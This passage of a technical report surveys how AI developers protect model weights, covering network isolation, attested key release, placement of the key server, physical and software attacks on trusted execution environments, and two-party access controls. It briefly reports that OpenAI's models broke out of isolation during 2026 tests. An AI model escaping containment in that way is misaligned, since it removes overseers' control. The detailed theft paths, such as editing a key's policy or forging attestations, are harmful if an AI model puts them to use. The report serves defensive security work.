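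Confidential computing for GPUs has advanced since 2024, when OpenAI called it "still nascent" and RAND judged it not ready for production. Apple's *Expanding Private Cloud Compute* announces that Apple is working with Google and NVIDIA to run new Apple Intelligence workloads on Google Cloud, under privacy commitments that previously applied only in Apple's data centres. This suggests that private inference on another company's servers is now a commercial product. But Apple's aim is to protect its users' data, and the announcement is not evidence that OpenAI, Anthropic or Google DeepMind protects its own weights this way.

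### OpenAI's call for isolation, and its research clusters

In its May 2024 post, OpenAI called for isolation from untrusted networks and from other customers of the same cloud provider.

OpenAI argued that "airgap", the usual word for a complete disconnection, is too vague for a service that has to answer requests. It preferred flexible network isolation, which lets AI systems work offline, separated from the internet and other untrusted networks. The separate networks that administrators use to manage the machines would need similar properties, since attackers could also get in through them. OpenAI accepted that this would not suit every use, such as internet-facing tools. The proposal is therefore least helpful for public services, although a weight-holding node behind an API server could still work without a direct route to the internet.

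The second kind, tenant isolation, separates a cloud provider's customers, or tenants, who may share its machines. OpenAI wanted designs that eliminate whole classes of flaws that could let an attacker with access to one tenant steal weights stored in another. It also wanted strong controls against risks from the provider itself, a risk that Anthropic's interim design leaves to its providers. Both kinds of isolation were goals rather than existing controls.

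A month later, OpenAI described controls that it was actually using, but in its research clusters rather than in production serving. The clusters run on Microsoft's Azure cloud and use Kubernetes, an open-source system that assigns containers to machines. OpenAI separates the work in several ways:

- Admission policies set a security baseline for workloads by controlling their containers' privileges and network access.
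- Network policies define how each workload may communicate with outside services.
- Private links connect the clusters to the storage that holds model weights, which reduces its exposure to the internet.
- For "some higher-risk tasks", OpenAI runs containers under gVisor, which puts an extra layer between a container and the machine's kernel.

These controls are sensible, but they solve a different problem from Anthropic's loader. Researchers constantly need to run new code on the weights, so that code has to be inside the boundary. A serving system repeats a narrow task, so its designers can keep most of the changing code outside. The research post doesn't show whether OpenAI's serving clusters use the same tools, stricter ones or something else.

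OpenAI had an outside consultancy try to break into the research environment, and its internal red team assessed it too, but the post doesn't include their findings. In 2026, OpenAI's models broke out of isolation during tests. The controls had probably changed by then, but the incident is a good reason not to treat a list of isolation measures as proof that they work.

OpenAI makes a broader claim about deployed models in *OpenAI for Countries*, an undated statement on its plans to work with other governments. It says that a security framework governs every model deployment and includes "hardware-backed security" and "zero-trust architecture". (Zero trust means checking every request for access, even one from inside the company's network.) The framework covers serving, but the statement doesn't specify which machines hold readable weights, what else runs on them or where the hardware protection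 applies.

### What Google's Private AI Compute shows about serving on TPUs

The most detailed public account of a working system is Google's *Private AI Compute in the cloud* (2025), a technical brief issued jointly with Google DeepMind. Private AI Compute sends requests too demanding for a phone to Gemini models in Google's data centres. In the brief, Google describes how the service keeps users' data private, even from Google itself. Google doesn't discuss the theft of weights there, but the machines that process users' data must also hold readable Gemini weights, so some of the protections probably protect the weights too.

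A request first reaches a frontend server, which passes it to a group of servers that choose where to run it. The chosen model server then runs Gemini on TPUs, Google's own accelerators. The frontend and the servers that direct requests run in TEEs on AMD processors. For the TPUs, Google uses a "hardened TPU platform", introduced with its sixth generation of TPUs, whose privacy and security properties it describes as "comparable to a typical TEE". This is a weaker claim than saying that the TPUs have a TEE, and it doesn't specify the differences.

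The brief says that only workloads that have passed attestation can start on these machines, and that the nodes attest to one another before they exchange data. Nobody can open a shell, a command line for running arbitrary commands, on any node in the system. Google says that it allows no human access to user data even in an emergency, although many companies keep an emergency route for engineers. If the TPU nodes work as described, an engineer could not log in to one and copy the weights.

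Google also paid the security consultancy NCC Group to review the service. *Private AI Compute in the Cloud* (Anderson, Bakos Lang and colleagues, 2025) summarises 100 person-days of work by ten consultants. The reviewers concluded that user data could escape only if one of three components allowed it: the TPU hardware, the Keystore service that holds cryptographic keys, or Borg Prime, which manages all tasks on Google's network. Google has procedures to stop a single insider from compromising any of them. They judged that users would have strong protection from malicious insiders, though Google as an organisation could still choose to extract their data.

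That last limitation hardly matters for weights, because Google owns them and can already copy them. The protection against insiders is more relevant, but it would only partly apply to weights, for several reasons.

Anderson and colleagues examined the paths by which user data might escape, but weights may have others. They found two sets of rules for administrators: a strict set for when the service is running, and a looser set for repairs, which requires a fresh installation. The looser rules do little harm to privacy because a freshly installed machine holds no user data. Judging the risk to weights would require knowing whether such a machine can fetch and decrypt them. The review covered the rules but not how Google had implemented them, and it excluded the AMD-based platform.

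The service also remains connected to much of Google. The consultants reviewed more than 370 entries on the lists of internal services that the frontend, the request-directing servers and the model servers may contact. Google told them that these lists add some protection but would not stop a malicious program, because it could ignore them. According to *Private AI Compute*, Google's blog post announcing the service, the service uses the same in-house infrastructure as Gmail and Search.

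The brief covers only Private AI Compute, but Google also sells access to Gemini through other services, such as its cloud business. If one of those services ran the same model on less protected machines, a thief could steal the weights there.

Google Cloud's *Google Infrastructure Security Design Overview* (2024), which covers Google's servers in general, describes a hardware root of trust, the component that starts the chain of checks when a machine boots. Depending on the server's age, this is Google's Titan chip, a lockable firmware chip or a microcontroller running Google's own security code. Each server also has its own identity, which can be tied to that hardware and to the software it booted. InfoQ (2017) summarised an early edition of the overview as saying that Google assumes no trust between services on its infrastructure and uses sandboxes and hardware virtualization to separate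 services on the same machine. More recently, *Titanium hardware security architecture at Google*, also from Google Cloud, said that Google Cloud's confidential-computing enclaves help isolate workloads from Google's own administrators and from other tenants.

Gemini's ordinary serving machines probably benefit from much of this. But a company's general server rules don't show what other software runs on a particular TPU node that holds the weights, or whether that node has the hardened platform.

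### What RAND asked for in 2024

RAND proposed isolation measures that become much stricter from SL3 to SL5. Each row of the table adds to the ones above it.

| Level | Where the weights may be | What may connect to them |
|---|---|---|
| SL3 | On machines shared with no less-secure software and no other organisation; if in the cloud, on a network dedicated to sensitive data | Security-reviewed software that makes copying difficult. For public inference, this could accept only text and return only tokens or their scores |
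| SL4 | In a setup physically separate from the outside world, from a single server to a whole data centre; in a TEE where available | Simple, specialised hardware that can't run arbitrary code and handles only requests for inference and, if necessary, training |
| SL5 | In a completely isolated network, or in tamper-resistant devices inside an SL4 setup | For the isolated network, only connections critical to production. The devices permit inference and limited fine-tuning, and their hardware prevents them from outputting weights |

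Even SL3 rules out running several customers' virtual machines on one server, which is normal in cloud computing. A trusted loader on such a server would fail the SL3 benchmark however good the hypervisor was. On a strict reading, a loader that shared a machine with Anthropic's own untrusted inference server would also fail, because RAND doesn't want less-secure software on the same machine. RAND might accept a TEE as an adequate substitute, since it presented the benchmarks as guidance, but the interim design doesn't have a full TEE.

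At SL4, RAND no longer trusts software or general-purpose hardware at critical points. It suspected that standard cloud services could not meet this level, and it ruled out any cloud arrangement that did not give the developer's hardware at least a separate room. The experts RAND interviewed overwhelmingly agreed that confidential computing was an important next step. RAND required the TEE to resist physical attacks and to run only audited, signed code that outputs nothing except the model's response. Anthropic's signed, reviewed programs partly meet the second requirement. But Anthropic relies on a provider's hypervisor, so the boundary is enforced by software rather than by hardware, as RAND wanted.

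RAND expected public services at SL5 to use devices modelled on hardware security modules (HSMs), which perform operations with a secret key but never reveal it. The new devices would use a model's weights to answer requests but would have no means of releasing the weights. RAND knew of no such device in 2024 and listed unsolved problems, including how to copy weights between devices as demand grows and how to stop users from extracting weights through fine-tuning. RAND took up the problem again in its 2026 design for secure inference facilities.

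RAND also wanted independent layers of security (two at SL3, four at SL4 and eight at SL5), each strong enough to hold if all the others fail. In Anthropic's interim design, an attacker who defeats the hypervisor may be able to read the weights directly, so by RAND's standard the hypervisor and the loader behind it should not count as two independent layers against that attack.

### How isolation fails, and what reveals it

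Leaving debug mode on can defeat an otherwise well-designed TEE, because it lets an attacker inspect the running program as an engineer would. Pattern Labs and Anthropic add that if a TEE in debug mode can decrypt the weights, they can probably be decrypted outside a TEE too. In that case the rules for releasing the key are at fault, and turning off debug mode on one machine won't fix them. A developer can check for this by starting a loader in debug mode and requesting the weights, which the system should refuse to release.

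An accelerator's protective features may not be switched on. In the paper's design, the program in the TEE has to enable memory isolation and disable debugging on the accelerator. A company's statement that it has bought chips with confidential computing therefore doesn't show that it is using the feature. A signed report from the chip on its current configuration would be better evidence.

Isolation can also fail gradually. A trusted loader starts small, but engineers may add a library to support a new model format or a tool to diagnose slow responses, and each addition brings code that can read the weights or help an attacker reach them. Machine-learning libraries such as PyTorch are a particular concern because they are large and depend on many other packages. RAND thought that popular platforms of this kind would probably fail a strict review. Small components can be dangerous too. If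 the loader contains a program that looks up network addresses, an attacker who controls the surrounding server could send it malformed answers to exploit a bug.

Pattern Labs and Anthropic recommend starting from an empty software image and adding only what the loader needs. An assessor could check whether a developer has kept to this by comparing the packages and open network ports in successive releases. A loader that changes every week, or has grown to include most of a standard operating system, has lost the design's main advantage.

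Diagnostic tools can also carry data across an otherwise sound boundary. When a program crashes, the system may save a copy of the program's memory, called a core dump. On a machine that holds weights, the dump could include them. Google disabled core dumps for Private AI Compute, and Anderson and colleagues watched over a shared screen as Google's staff crashed three of its main programs without producing one. But they found that developers could still read the programs' error output, and that two settings on the model server allowed a remote form of core dump. Google answered that it removes sensitive data from the logs and that the remote feature collects only metadata. The consultants could not verify all of this, but they would not have known to ask about these features if they had seen only an architecture diagram.

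RAND recommended more direct tests. At SL3, the developer frequently compares the software on its machines with an approved copy and investigates any difference. At SL4, the developer runs a program inside the protected setup, where the program continually tries to copy itself and contact an address on the internet, while a team looks for other ways to get information out. If the program makes contact, the isolation has a gap, and the developer can trace the program's route.

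## Releasing decryption keys only to machines that prove what they run

Even an isolated node must get the key to the encrypted weights before it can load them. If any machine with the right password can get the key, a stolen password is enough to get the weights. With attested key release, the key management system (KMS) also requires proof of what the machine is running.

### The exchange between a node and the KMS

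Pattern Labs and Anthropic give a reference design for this exchange. As before, *d* is the data key that encrypts the weights, and *k* is the key in the KMS that wraps *d*. A node loads the model as follows.

1. The server goes through a measured boot, in which its hardware records hashes ("measurements") of the software, including the program inside the trusted execution environment (TEE).
2. The program in the TEE creates a temporary pair of keys: a public key *p*, and a private key that never leaves the TEE.
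3. The hardware signs an attestation document containing the measurements and *p*.
4. The program opens an encrypted connection to the KMS and sends it the document and the wrapped key. The connection runs through the rest of the server, which an attacker may control.
5. The KMS checks that genuine hardware signed the document and that its policy allows the measured software.
6. If both checks succeed, the KMS unwraps *d* with *k*, encrypts *d* with *p* and returns the result.
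7. The program recovers *d* with its private key and decrypts the weights inside the TEE.

The two messages that matter most are:

- attestation document = Sign(hardware key, measurements and *p*)
- reply from the KMS = Encrypt(*p*, *d*)

The temporary key makes it safe to send the exchange through a hostile server. An attacker there can copy the reply but can't decrypt it without the private key. If the attacker sends the KMS an old attestation document, they get another reply they can't decrypt, and if they replace *p* with their own public key, the signature becomes invalid.

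If an attacker adds one line to the loading program so that it writes the decrypted weights to a disk, the program's hash changes and the KMS rejects the request at step 5. To succeed, the attacker would have to get the new hash approved, find a flaw in an approved version, or forge an attestation document.

The key management service (KMS) checks a node only when the node loads the model. An attacker who later exploits a bug in the running program is attacking a node that already has the key.

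Because nodes rarely need the KMS, a developer can watch it closely. Pattern Labs and Anthropic recommend logging every use of the KMS to decrypt weights and, for particularly risky models, keeping the KMS offline until a node needs it. Keeping it offline would be hard for a public service that starts new nodes throughout the day, but such a service could compare the number of keys released with the number of nodes started and investigate any difference.

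### Where to put the KMS

The most convenient choice is the cloud provider's own KMS, which may already be able to check attestation documents. The model's owner could instead run a KMS on its own machine, perhaps with another provider or in its own building. The paper's last option is to run the KMS inside the TEE, next to the program that loads the model.

Pattern Labs and Anthropic show what is at stake with the example of a thief who takes over a developer's administrator account on AWS. The thief:

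1. finds the encrypted weights in a storage bucket;
2. looks up which key in Amazon's KMS protects them;
3. edits that key's policy to allow the stolen account to decrypt;
4. uses the KMS to decrypt the weights.

The thief never has to pass attestation. The original policy may have released the key only to an approved TEE, but the thief has added a rule that doesn't require one. The attack works even if the TEE and its hardware have no faults.

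With the KMS on the owner's machine, the thief can't carry out step 3, because the cloud account has no authority over the policy. The thief gets only encrypted files. Pattern Labs and Anthropic write that this option eliminates the risk of policy edits, which slightly overstates the protection, because a thief could instead steal the account of whoever administers the separate KMS. The machine also has to be outside the stolen account's reach. Running the KMS on a virtual machine in the same cloud account would gain the developer little, since the thief could probably copy or reconfigure that machine.

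A KMS inside the TEE can have its policy built into the measured program. An administrator then can't change the policy through settings, and anyone who rewrites the program changes its hash. The thief would have to attack the process that builds and approves the program.

| Place for the KMS | Does the policy edit work? | Can the cloud provider use the key? | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cloud provider's service | Yes | Yes, if it bypasses its own controls | Trusting the provider and every account that can edit the policy |
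| Owner's machine | No, if the stolen account can't control that machine | No, if the machine is elsewhere | Building a secure KMS and connecting to it over an outside network |
| Inside the TEE | No | Not unless it defeats the TEE | Building a secure KMS and keeping its keys when the TEE restarts |

RAND's SL4 benchmark specifies that the key encrypting the weights should be generated within the TEE and stored only there. Pattern Labs and Anthropic read this as "effectively requiring" a KMS inside the TEE at SL4 and SL5. Their reading follows RAND's wording closely, since with either of the other placements the key originates outside the TEE and stays under the control of whoever runs the KMS. A developer could argue that a KMS in a separate TEE would serve the same purpose, because no administrator could read the key there either, but the data key would then have to be sent from one TEE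 to another.

A cloud provider's key management service (KMS) may already fall short at SL3. RAND's benchmark prohibits sharing machines with other organisations at that level, and the rule also covers machines that store encryption keys. Read strictly, this excludes a KMS that handles many customers' keys on the same hardware, although a provider could set aside dedicated hardware for one developer.

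Putting the KMS inside the TEE is difficult. Some TEEs have no permanent storage, so a key created inside one disappears when it restarts. Pattern Labs and Anthropic suggest a TEE that never shuts down and keeps the key in encrypted memory, but they acknowledge that this complicates the engineering. If each key must stay in the TEE that created it, a service with 68 servers needs 68 keys and 68 separately encrypted copies of the weights, unless the TEEs can verify one another and share a key.

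Losing a key can also mean losing the weights it protects. At SL5, RAND accepted this risk and ruled out any system for recovering lost keys. The rule follows from the AWS example, since an administrator who can restore a colleague's access can also give access to a thief.

None of these placements protects an unencrypted copy left over from training. Pattern Labs and Anthropic therefore recommend destroying such copies once the encrypted version is ready, or training the model inside a TEE as well.

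### What Anthropic, OpenAI and Google have published

In the 2025 post on its trusted loader, Anthropic described a design in which a keyserver "can check" a machine's proof and release keys only if the proof is satisfactory. The proof would come from a trusted platform module (TPM), a security component that takes the boot measurements. Both the keyserver and the loader were still research. In the interim design, even if the keyserver checked the proof correctly, it could release the key to a machine whose hypervisor could read the loader's memory.

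Whether the policy edit would work depends on where the keyserver is, which Anthropic didn't specify. Anthropic was exploring independent keyservers, run by other parties who would validate the code themselves. This could reassure customers that Anthropic alone could not unlock their data. The benefit is less clear for weights, because Anthropic's paper with Pattern Labs warns against leaving the key with anyone but the model's owner if only software rules prevent its misuse. Requiring approval from both Anthropic and an outside keyserver might avoid this problem, but the post doesn't go into that much detail.

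In May 2024, OpenAI proposed applying the same idea to GPUs, which would prove that they were genuine and unaltered. The weights would stay encrypted until they were loaded onto the GPU, so a hacker who controlled the server or its storage would find only encrypted files. Each GPU would also have its own cryptographic identity, so a developer could encrypt weights for particular GPUs or groups of GPUs. This goes further than the exchange above, in which any genuine machine running approved software can get the key.

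OpenAI wrote that the technology's success was "far from given". It noted that confidential computing on ordinary processors had suffered from vulnerabilities, and it expected the GPU versions to have flaws too.

OpenAI has since designed its own accelerator, which gives it a chance to build these features in. In June 2026, OpenAI (2026) and the chipmaker Broadcom unveiled Jalapeño, a chip for running language models, and said they planned to begin deploying it by the end of the year. Samples were already running one of OpenAI's coding models in the lab. The announcement covers speed, energy use and manufacturing partners, and says a technical report on performance will follow. It doesn't mention attestation, encryption or the protection of weights. Jalapeño may have such features, but OpenAI can't rely on the ones NVIDIA builds into its GPUs.

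OpenAI's job advertisement for a *Hardware Platform Security Architect* describes a team working on key management and secure hardware "from boot measurements to GPU confidential computation". The architect would help to design secure chips and deploy systems that use TPMs and several kinds of TEE. This is good evidence that OpenAI intends to use the technology, but it doesn't show which of the company's serving machines have it.

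Google has documented attested key release as a working product for its cloud customers. The product, Confidential Space, lets several organisations process data together without revealing it to one another or to Google. Lugani and Narjala (2026) explain in *Verifiable, private AI* that customers can have an Intel service verify the environment before their encryption keys are released, so they don't have to rely on Google to check its own machines. Confidential Space also supports NVIDIA's Hopper GPUs, so customers can run AI models in it.

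However, Intel's involvement wouldn't necessarily stop the policy edit. Intel's service checks whether an environment is genuine, but the key's policy determines whether that check is required. If an attacker can use a stolen administrator account to add a rule that skips attestation, they can bypass the check regardless of who runs it.

Lugani and Narjala do not say that Google protects its own Gemini weights this way. They describe Confidential Space's support for NVIDIA GPUs, whereas Private AI Compute runs Gemini on Google's TPUs. Google's account of Private AI Compute doesn't describe how a node gets the key to the weights.

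| Source | What it describes | Claim status | Own served models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, 2025 | Keyserver that checks the trusted loader | Under research | Intended |
| OpenAI, 2024 | Weights that only verified, authorised GPUs can decrypt | Recommended and under research | Intended |
| OpenAI, June 2026 | Jalapeño chip | No claim about attestation | Chip intended for them |
| Lugani and Narjala, 2026 | Key release in Confidential Space | Implemented for customers | Not stated |

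### How key release fails without anyone breaking the hardware

#### Old versions that still have approval

When engineers fix a flaw in the loading program, they give the KMS the new version's hash. If they forget to remove the old hash, an attacker can start the old version, present a valid attestation document, obtain the key and exploit the flaw. Pattern Labs and Anthropic call this "Bring Your Own Vulnerable Enclave" ("enclave" is another word for a TEE).

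It is a warning sign if more versions are approved than are in use. Two approved versions may be normal while a developer moves its servers from one version to the next, but ten would be hard to justify. An assessor can also start a retired version and request the key to check whether the system still releases it.

The same problem can affect the processor's firmware, where it's harder to fix. AMD designed SEV-SNP, the TEE technology in its server processors, so that old firmware could not sign a report claiming to be newer. Shen and Qin (2026), in *Insecure Despite Proven Updated*, defeated this protection on Milan, the first generation of processors with SEV-SNP. Using only software, they exploited a flaw in old firmware to extract the secret from which the chip derives its signing keys, and could then forge a report for any firmware version.

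AMD responded that no action was necessary because the attack begins with a flaw that had already been disclosed. That is a weak answer for anyone running a KMS, because the version number was meant to show that a machine no longer had the old flaw, and on these chips it can be false. A cautious developer would not release keys to any chip of that generation.

#### Signatures that nobody checks properly

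If the KMS validates signatures incorrectly, an attacker can replace the approved program with a malicious one and still pass the check. Developers that write their own KMS are particularly at risk, and Pattern Labs and Anthropic describe checking attestation documents as a potentially difficult engineering task. Even a correct check fails if the signature relies on a weak hash function that lets two different programs have the same hash.

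Large companies make this kind of mistake too. Google's security researchers found a faulty signature check in the component of AMD's processors that loads microcode, the low-level instructions that control the chip (The Hacker News, 2025). Someone with administrator rights on the server could load malicious microcode and undermine the virtual machines that SEV-SNP was supposed to protect.

A developer can test its KMS with documents it should reject, such as one with a single altered byte or one signed with the wrong key. If the KMS releases a key for either, step 5 of the exchange offers no protection.

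#### Programs that nobody can rebuild

A hash identifies a program without revealing what the program does. Reviewers read source code, but the machine runs a compiled version, and a compromised build server could add malicious code that isn't in the source. The KMS would then approve the program because its hash would match the expected one.

A reproducible build always produces the same output from the same source code. One party builds the program and publishes the result, then the others build it themselves and compare. Pattern Labs and Anthropic stress that every stage has to be reproducible. The stages are usually compiling the program, packing it with the files it needs, and turning the package into an image that the TEE can run. If any stage adds the current time, for example, two builds of the same source code will have different hashes, and a malicious difference will be hard to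 tell from a harmless one.

When a compiled program can't be reproduced exactly from its source code, experts can use analysis tools to compare the two, or the developer can use a program that an outside group has built and checked. Both methods are weaker because they rely on the skill or honesty of whoever did the checking.

The tools used in the build need protection as well. Pattern Labs and Anthropic cite a 2016 conference talk on Intel's TEEs in which the speakers showed that the official build tools were downloaded over an unencrypted connection. Anyone with enough access to the network could have inserted malware into the tools.

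Reproducible builds would help Anthropic's design even though Anthropic would own both the program and the weights. The build server's signature shows where a program came from, but not whether the server had malware. If malware had altered the original, a second team could detect the change by rebuilding the program on separate machines and comparing the results.

#### Keys that protect too much for too long

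Pattern Labs and Anthropic warn that thieves could steal encrypted weights and store them until someone compromises the KMS or finds a way to break the encryption. Changing the key afterwards doesn't protect the stolen copy, which the old key can still decrypt. Pattern Labs and Anthropic also advise against using one KMS key for many copies of a model, because one leak would expose them all and because some ciphers become less secure after encrypting very large amounts of data.

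### Physical attacks, and the assumptions they broke

Attested key release assumes that a processor keeps its signing key secret and correctly reports what it is running. Researchers showed in 2025 and 2026 that neither assumption is certain to hold if an attacker can open the server. They attacked the main TEE technologies for server processors, including Intel's TDX and AMD's SEV-SNP, both of which protect whole virtual machines.

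Security engineers had often assumed that such attacks needed a well-equipped laboratory. Earlier work put the cost of the equipment at about $170,000. Chuang, Seto and colleagues (2026), in *TEE.fail*, carried out an attack for less than $1,000, using second-hand parts and a device placed between the processor and its memory. Schneier (2025), in *New Attacks Against Secure Enclaves*, described the attack as taking three minutes, though the attacker must also control the server's operating system.

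Chuang and colleagues extracted the attestation signing key from fully updated Intel machines. With that key, they could sign a report for any software on a computer without TEE protection. They also passed NVIDIA's check for confidential computing by presenting an attestation from a different computer while their own GPU work ran unprotected. The researchers told SecurityWeek that NVIDIA's system was vulnerable because it uses a confidential virtual machine on the main processor as its trust anchor. A secure accelerator may therefore offer little protection if attackers can forge attestations for the processor beside it.

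In September 2026, De Meulemeester, Gloor and colleagues broke a different assumption in *DDRop*, that encrypted memory always holds the latest data. Their device costs $159 in parts, and after one brief visit to install it, an attacker can do the rest in software. On Intel TDX, they could start a virtual machine running any software they liked and have it report the measurements of a legitimate one. A KMS that relied on those measurements would release the key. According to The Hacker News' *New DDRop Attack Breaks Intel TDX and AMD SEV-SNP Confidential Computing* (2026), this was the first such attack to break the integrity of an up-to-date TDX system. Earlier ones had only read its data.

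#### How the chipmakers replied

In *Compromising Trusted Execution Environments through DDR5 Memory Bus Interposition* (2025), its response to TEE.fail, AMD says it does not plan to provide mitigations because physical attacks are out of scope for SEV-SNP. In *TEE.fail* (2025), Intel likewise keeps its earlier statement that such attacks are out of scope.

Neither company could easily fix the problem in existing chips. *TEE Anchor* (2026), a proposal for limiting the damage from physical attacks, traces the 2025 attacks largely to how current processors encrypt memory. The same data at the same address always looks the same when encrypted, and changing that requires new hardware. Chuang and colleagues explain that Intel's earlier TEEs for personal computers had stronger memory protection, but it covered only 512 megabytes. Server versions use weaker protection so that they can cover a terabyte.

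The chipmakers' position is consistent, since they had not promised to stop physical attacks. But RAND requires a TEE to protect against such attacks at SL4. By Intel's and AMD's own descriptions, TDX and SEV-SNP don't meet that requirement on their own, so a developer aiming for SL4 would have to add physical security around them or wait for better chips.

#### Whether a guarded data centre is enough

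Defenders of the chipmakers' position usually argue that guards and locked doors protect cloud servers. *TEE Anchor* accepts that these make the attacks harder. De Meulemeester and colleagues reply that confidential computing is supposed to protect data even from the cloud provider, and list people who could still reach a server: technicians, contractors, anyone who handles it during delivery, and authorities who compel access.

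A more serious objection to key release is that an attacker who extracts a signing key from a server bought for the purpose may never have to enter the developer's data centre. The attacker could forge a report that this server is running the approved loader and use it to request the decryption key from the developer's KMS. The attacker would also need a copy of the encrypted weights and a network connection to the KMS, but stronger physical security at the data centre wouldn't prevent the attack.

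The remedy is for the KMS to check which machine is requesting a key as well as what it runs. Chuang and colleagues suggest verifying that the hardware is in a secure location or, more strictly, accepting only a list of known processors. Such a list should be easier to maintain for a single developer with its own fleet than for the open networks they studied, which anyone can join. OpenAI's idea of encrypting weights for particular GPUs would have a similar effect, as long as nobody could copy a GPU's identity.

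Other research confirms that proving what software a machine runs does not reliably prove which machine it is. SC Media's *Confidential computing's remote attestation protocol may have fundamental flaw* (2026) describes work led by Muhammad Usama Sardar of TU Dresden on attested TLS, which combines attestation with an encrypted connection. An attacker could divert the connection so that a client verified a genuine server but encrypted its data for a malicious one. The researchers tested seven ways of tying the proof to the connection, and none prevented this attack. The exchange described by Pattern Labs and Anthropic should be less exposed, because the KMS encrypts the data key with the public key in the signed document. A simpler KMS that relied only on the connection could send the key to the wrong machine.

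#### Attacks that need no physical access

Some recent attacks need only software, so chipmakers can't dismiss them as physical. *Mior* (2026) presents a software-only attack on SEV-SNP in which a malicious hypervisor can read protected virtual machines or forge valid attestation reports. *SKYFALL* also uses software to recover data from virtual machines under SEV-SNP, and AMD assigned the flaw a vulnerability number. Both attacks assume that the attacker controls the server's privileged software, which a TEE is supposed to withstand.

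| Research | Access needed | Assumption that failed |
|---|---|---|
| Chuang and colleagues | Physical, plus the operating system | The processor keeps its signing key secret |
| De Meulemeester and colleagues | One physical visit, plus privileged software | Encrypted memory holds the latest data |
| Shen and Qin | Software and firmware | Old firmware can't pose as new |
| *Mior* | Privileged software | The processor has set up its memory protections |
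| *SKYFALL* | Privileged software | Protected data doesn't leak through the processor's cache |

Developers can add some defences to the attestation policy as chipmakers release them. For example, AMD's firmware now checks for one kind of memory tampering at boot and reports the check in the attestation document, according to *AMD SEV-SNP* (2026), a primer on the technology. A KMS can refuse any machine that doesn't report this check. But Shen and Qin note that Battering RAM, one of the physical attacks from 2025, evades boot checks by starting its tampering later. A policy that is never updated will therefore become less reliable as researchers find new attacks, even if the developer's software stays the same.

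## Controlling which people and services can reach the weights

Attested key release determines which machines can decrypt a model's weights, but people write the rules for it and maintain the machines. A developer therefore also has to control what its own staff and programs can do. Published descriptions tend to call all of this "access to weights", although the phrase covers three different powers:

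- Copying: a person reads the weight files, perhaps to move a new model to the serving system or to investigate a fault.
- Loading: a program puts the weights on an accelerator. In a public service this happens every time a node starts, usually with nobody watching.
- Changing the rules: an administrator decides who or what may copy or load, for example by editing a storage permission or adding a colleague to a group.

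Requiring a colleague's approval works for an engineer who needs the files twice a month, but it would be impractical for dozens of servers that restart at all hours. The power to change the access rules is the easiest permission to overlook. In the AWS example above, the stolen account wasn't allowed to decrypt the weights until the thief used it to change the key's policy.

Someone can use a model without having any of these powers. A commentary on Anthropic's second risk report, ai.rud.is' *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), describes an April 2026 incident in which contractors at data-labelling companies exploited a flaw to get an API key. The key let them send unauthorised requests to several Claude models, one of which was reachable for about two weeks, but they never reached the weights.

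### Why few people need to read the weights

Since most people can use a model without reading its weights, RAND suggested protecting the weights with interfaces that make copying difficult. For example, a researcher who wants to test a model on a thousand questions can send them to a service and get the answers back without opening the weight files.

The interface largely determines how many people need permission to copy the weights. If researchers have to work with the weight files directly, everyone who runs an experiment needs to read them. If researchers can use a good service instead, access to the files can be limited to the people who maintain the storage and the service. RAND's benchmarks, set out above, restrict the interface further at each level from SL3 to SL5.

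In its October 2024 plans, Anthropic similarly proposed "robust, user-friendly tooling without direct access to model weights". Ease of use matters for security because researchers will ask for exceptions if the tools are slow or awkward. But this approach also requires more trust in the people who write and maintain the tools, since a flaw in them could expose the weights.

RAND based its recommendations largely on interviews with 32 experts, including 14 senior staff at frontier AI companies and two specialists in insider threats. The interviews are good evidence of which restrictions developers could work with, but weaker evidence of how a determined employee would get around them.

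### Anthropic's two-party authorization

Anthropic requires two-party authorization for any employee who needs access to model weights. Its May 2025 ASL-3 report describes an automated system with four steps.

1. The employee logs in with a physical security key.
2. The employee gives a reason for needing access.
3. A second person authorises the request at the time it is made.
4. The permission expires automatically after a limited period.

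The physical key stops a thief who has only a password. The employee's stated reason gives the approver something to check, and investigators could later compare it with what the employee did. Because approval comes at the time of the request, an employee can't collect permissions in advance. Expiry removes permissions that nobody would remember to withdraw. Anthropic adds that expiry helps with detection, because security staff have less to monitor when fewer people hold access at any moment.

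Anthropic says only that the system makes the compromise of any one account "less likely" to expose the weights. How much less likely depends on who can approve a request, which Anthropic has not published. If any colleague can, a thief who controls two ordinary accounts could use one to make the request and the other to approve it. This would be harder if only a small security team could approve requests, because the thief would need one of a few well-guarded accounts. Anthropic also hasn't published how long a permission lasts.

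#### Reaching the weights by changing code

An engineer who can't open the weight files might still be able to change a program that can. Anthropic's 2024 plans addressed this by pairing approval with mandatory review of production code. The stated purpose of both was to remove "persistent, high-privilege access to model weights".

By May 2025, Anthropic had tightened its rules for the code repositories that hold model weights and security infrastructure. Engineers must sign their changes cryptographically, specific teams own the most important parts, and some changes need additional reviews. Anthropic also uses Claude to help review routine changes, especially to less sensitive files. This is a reasonable way to save reviewers' time, but someone has to decide which changes are routine, and an attacker would try to make a malicious change look routine.

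#### Copies on other companies' clouds

Anthropic's approval system can't directly restrict a cloud provider's administrators, who have their own access to the machines. This matters for inference because Claude runs on Amazon's, Google's and Microsoft's AI platforms as well as on Anthropic's direct service, according to Anthropic's February 2026 report.

Under ASL-3, Anthropic requires outside partners to have equivalent controls, including role-based access, code review by several people, audit logs and approval for access to model deployments. Anthropic has not described how each partner meets this requirement.

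### The access controls on Anthropic's 2026 list

Anthropic's February 2026 report lists ten notable controls for protecting weights, five of which deal directly with access. The last column of the table is inferred from how such controls generally work; Anthropic did not publish it.

| Control | What it requires | What could still get past it |
|---|---|---|
| Two-party approval | A second employee approves requests for weights and other sensitive resources | Two colluding employees, or two hijacked accounts |
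| Hardware security keys | Staff log in with a physical token that works only on specific web domains | Malware that takes over a session after login |
| Device authorization | Only approved, company-managed devices can log in to systems containing weights | Malware on an approved laptop |
| Short sessions | Privileged cloud identities must re-authenticate every hour | A theft that takes less than an hour |
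| Network source policies | Operations on sensitive resources must come from approved network locations | An attacker who is already inside an approved network |

The other five are limits on outgoing bandwidth, a rule that employees' devices can run only pre-approved software, restrictions on where weights can be stored in the cloud, separation between networks of different sensitivity, and central monitoring for unusual activity.

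The controls are much stronger together than any one of them is alone. Suppose a thief steals a session token, the piece of data that keeps an employee logged in. The token is useless from the thief's own computer because the network policy rejects the request. The thief could instead install malware on the employee's laptop, which is an approved device and may be connected to an approved network. The rule on pre-approved software is meant to block that malware. If that rule fails, the thief still needs a second person's approval, and must either finish within the hour or wait for the employee to log in again.

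An hour is long enough to copy a 1.6-terabyte model over a connection of about 3.6 gigabits per second, which is ordinary in a data centre. The hourly limit therefore relies on the bandwidth limits to slow theft.

#### What changed by August 2026

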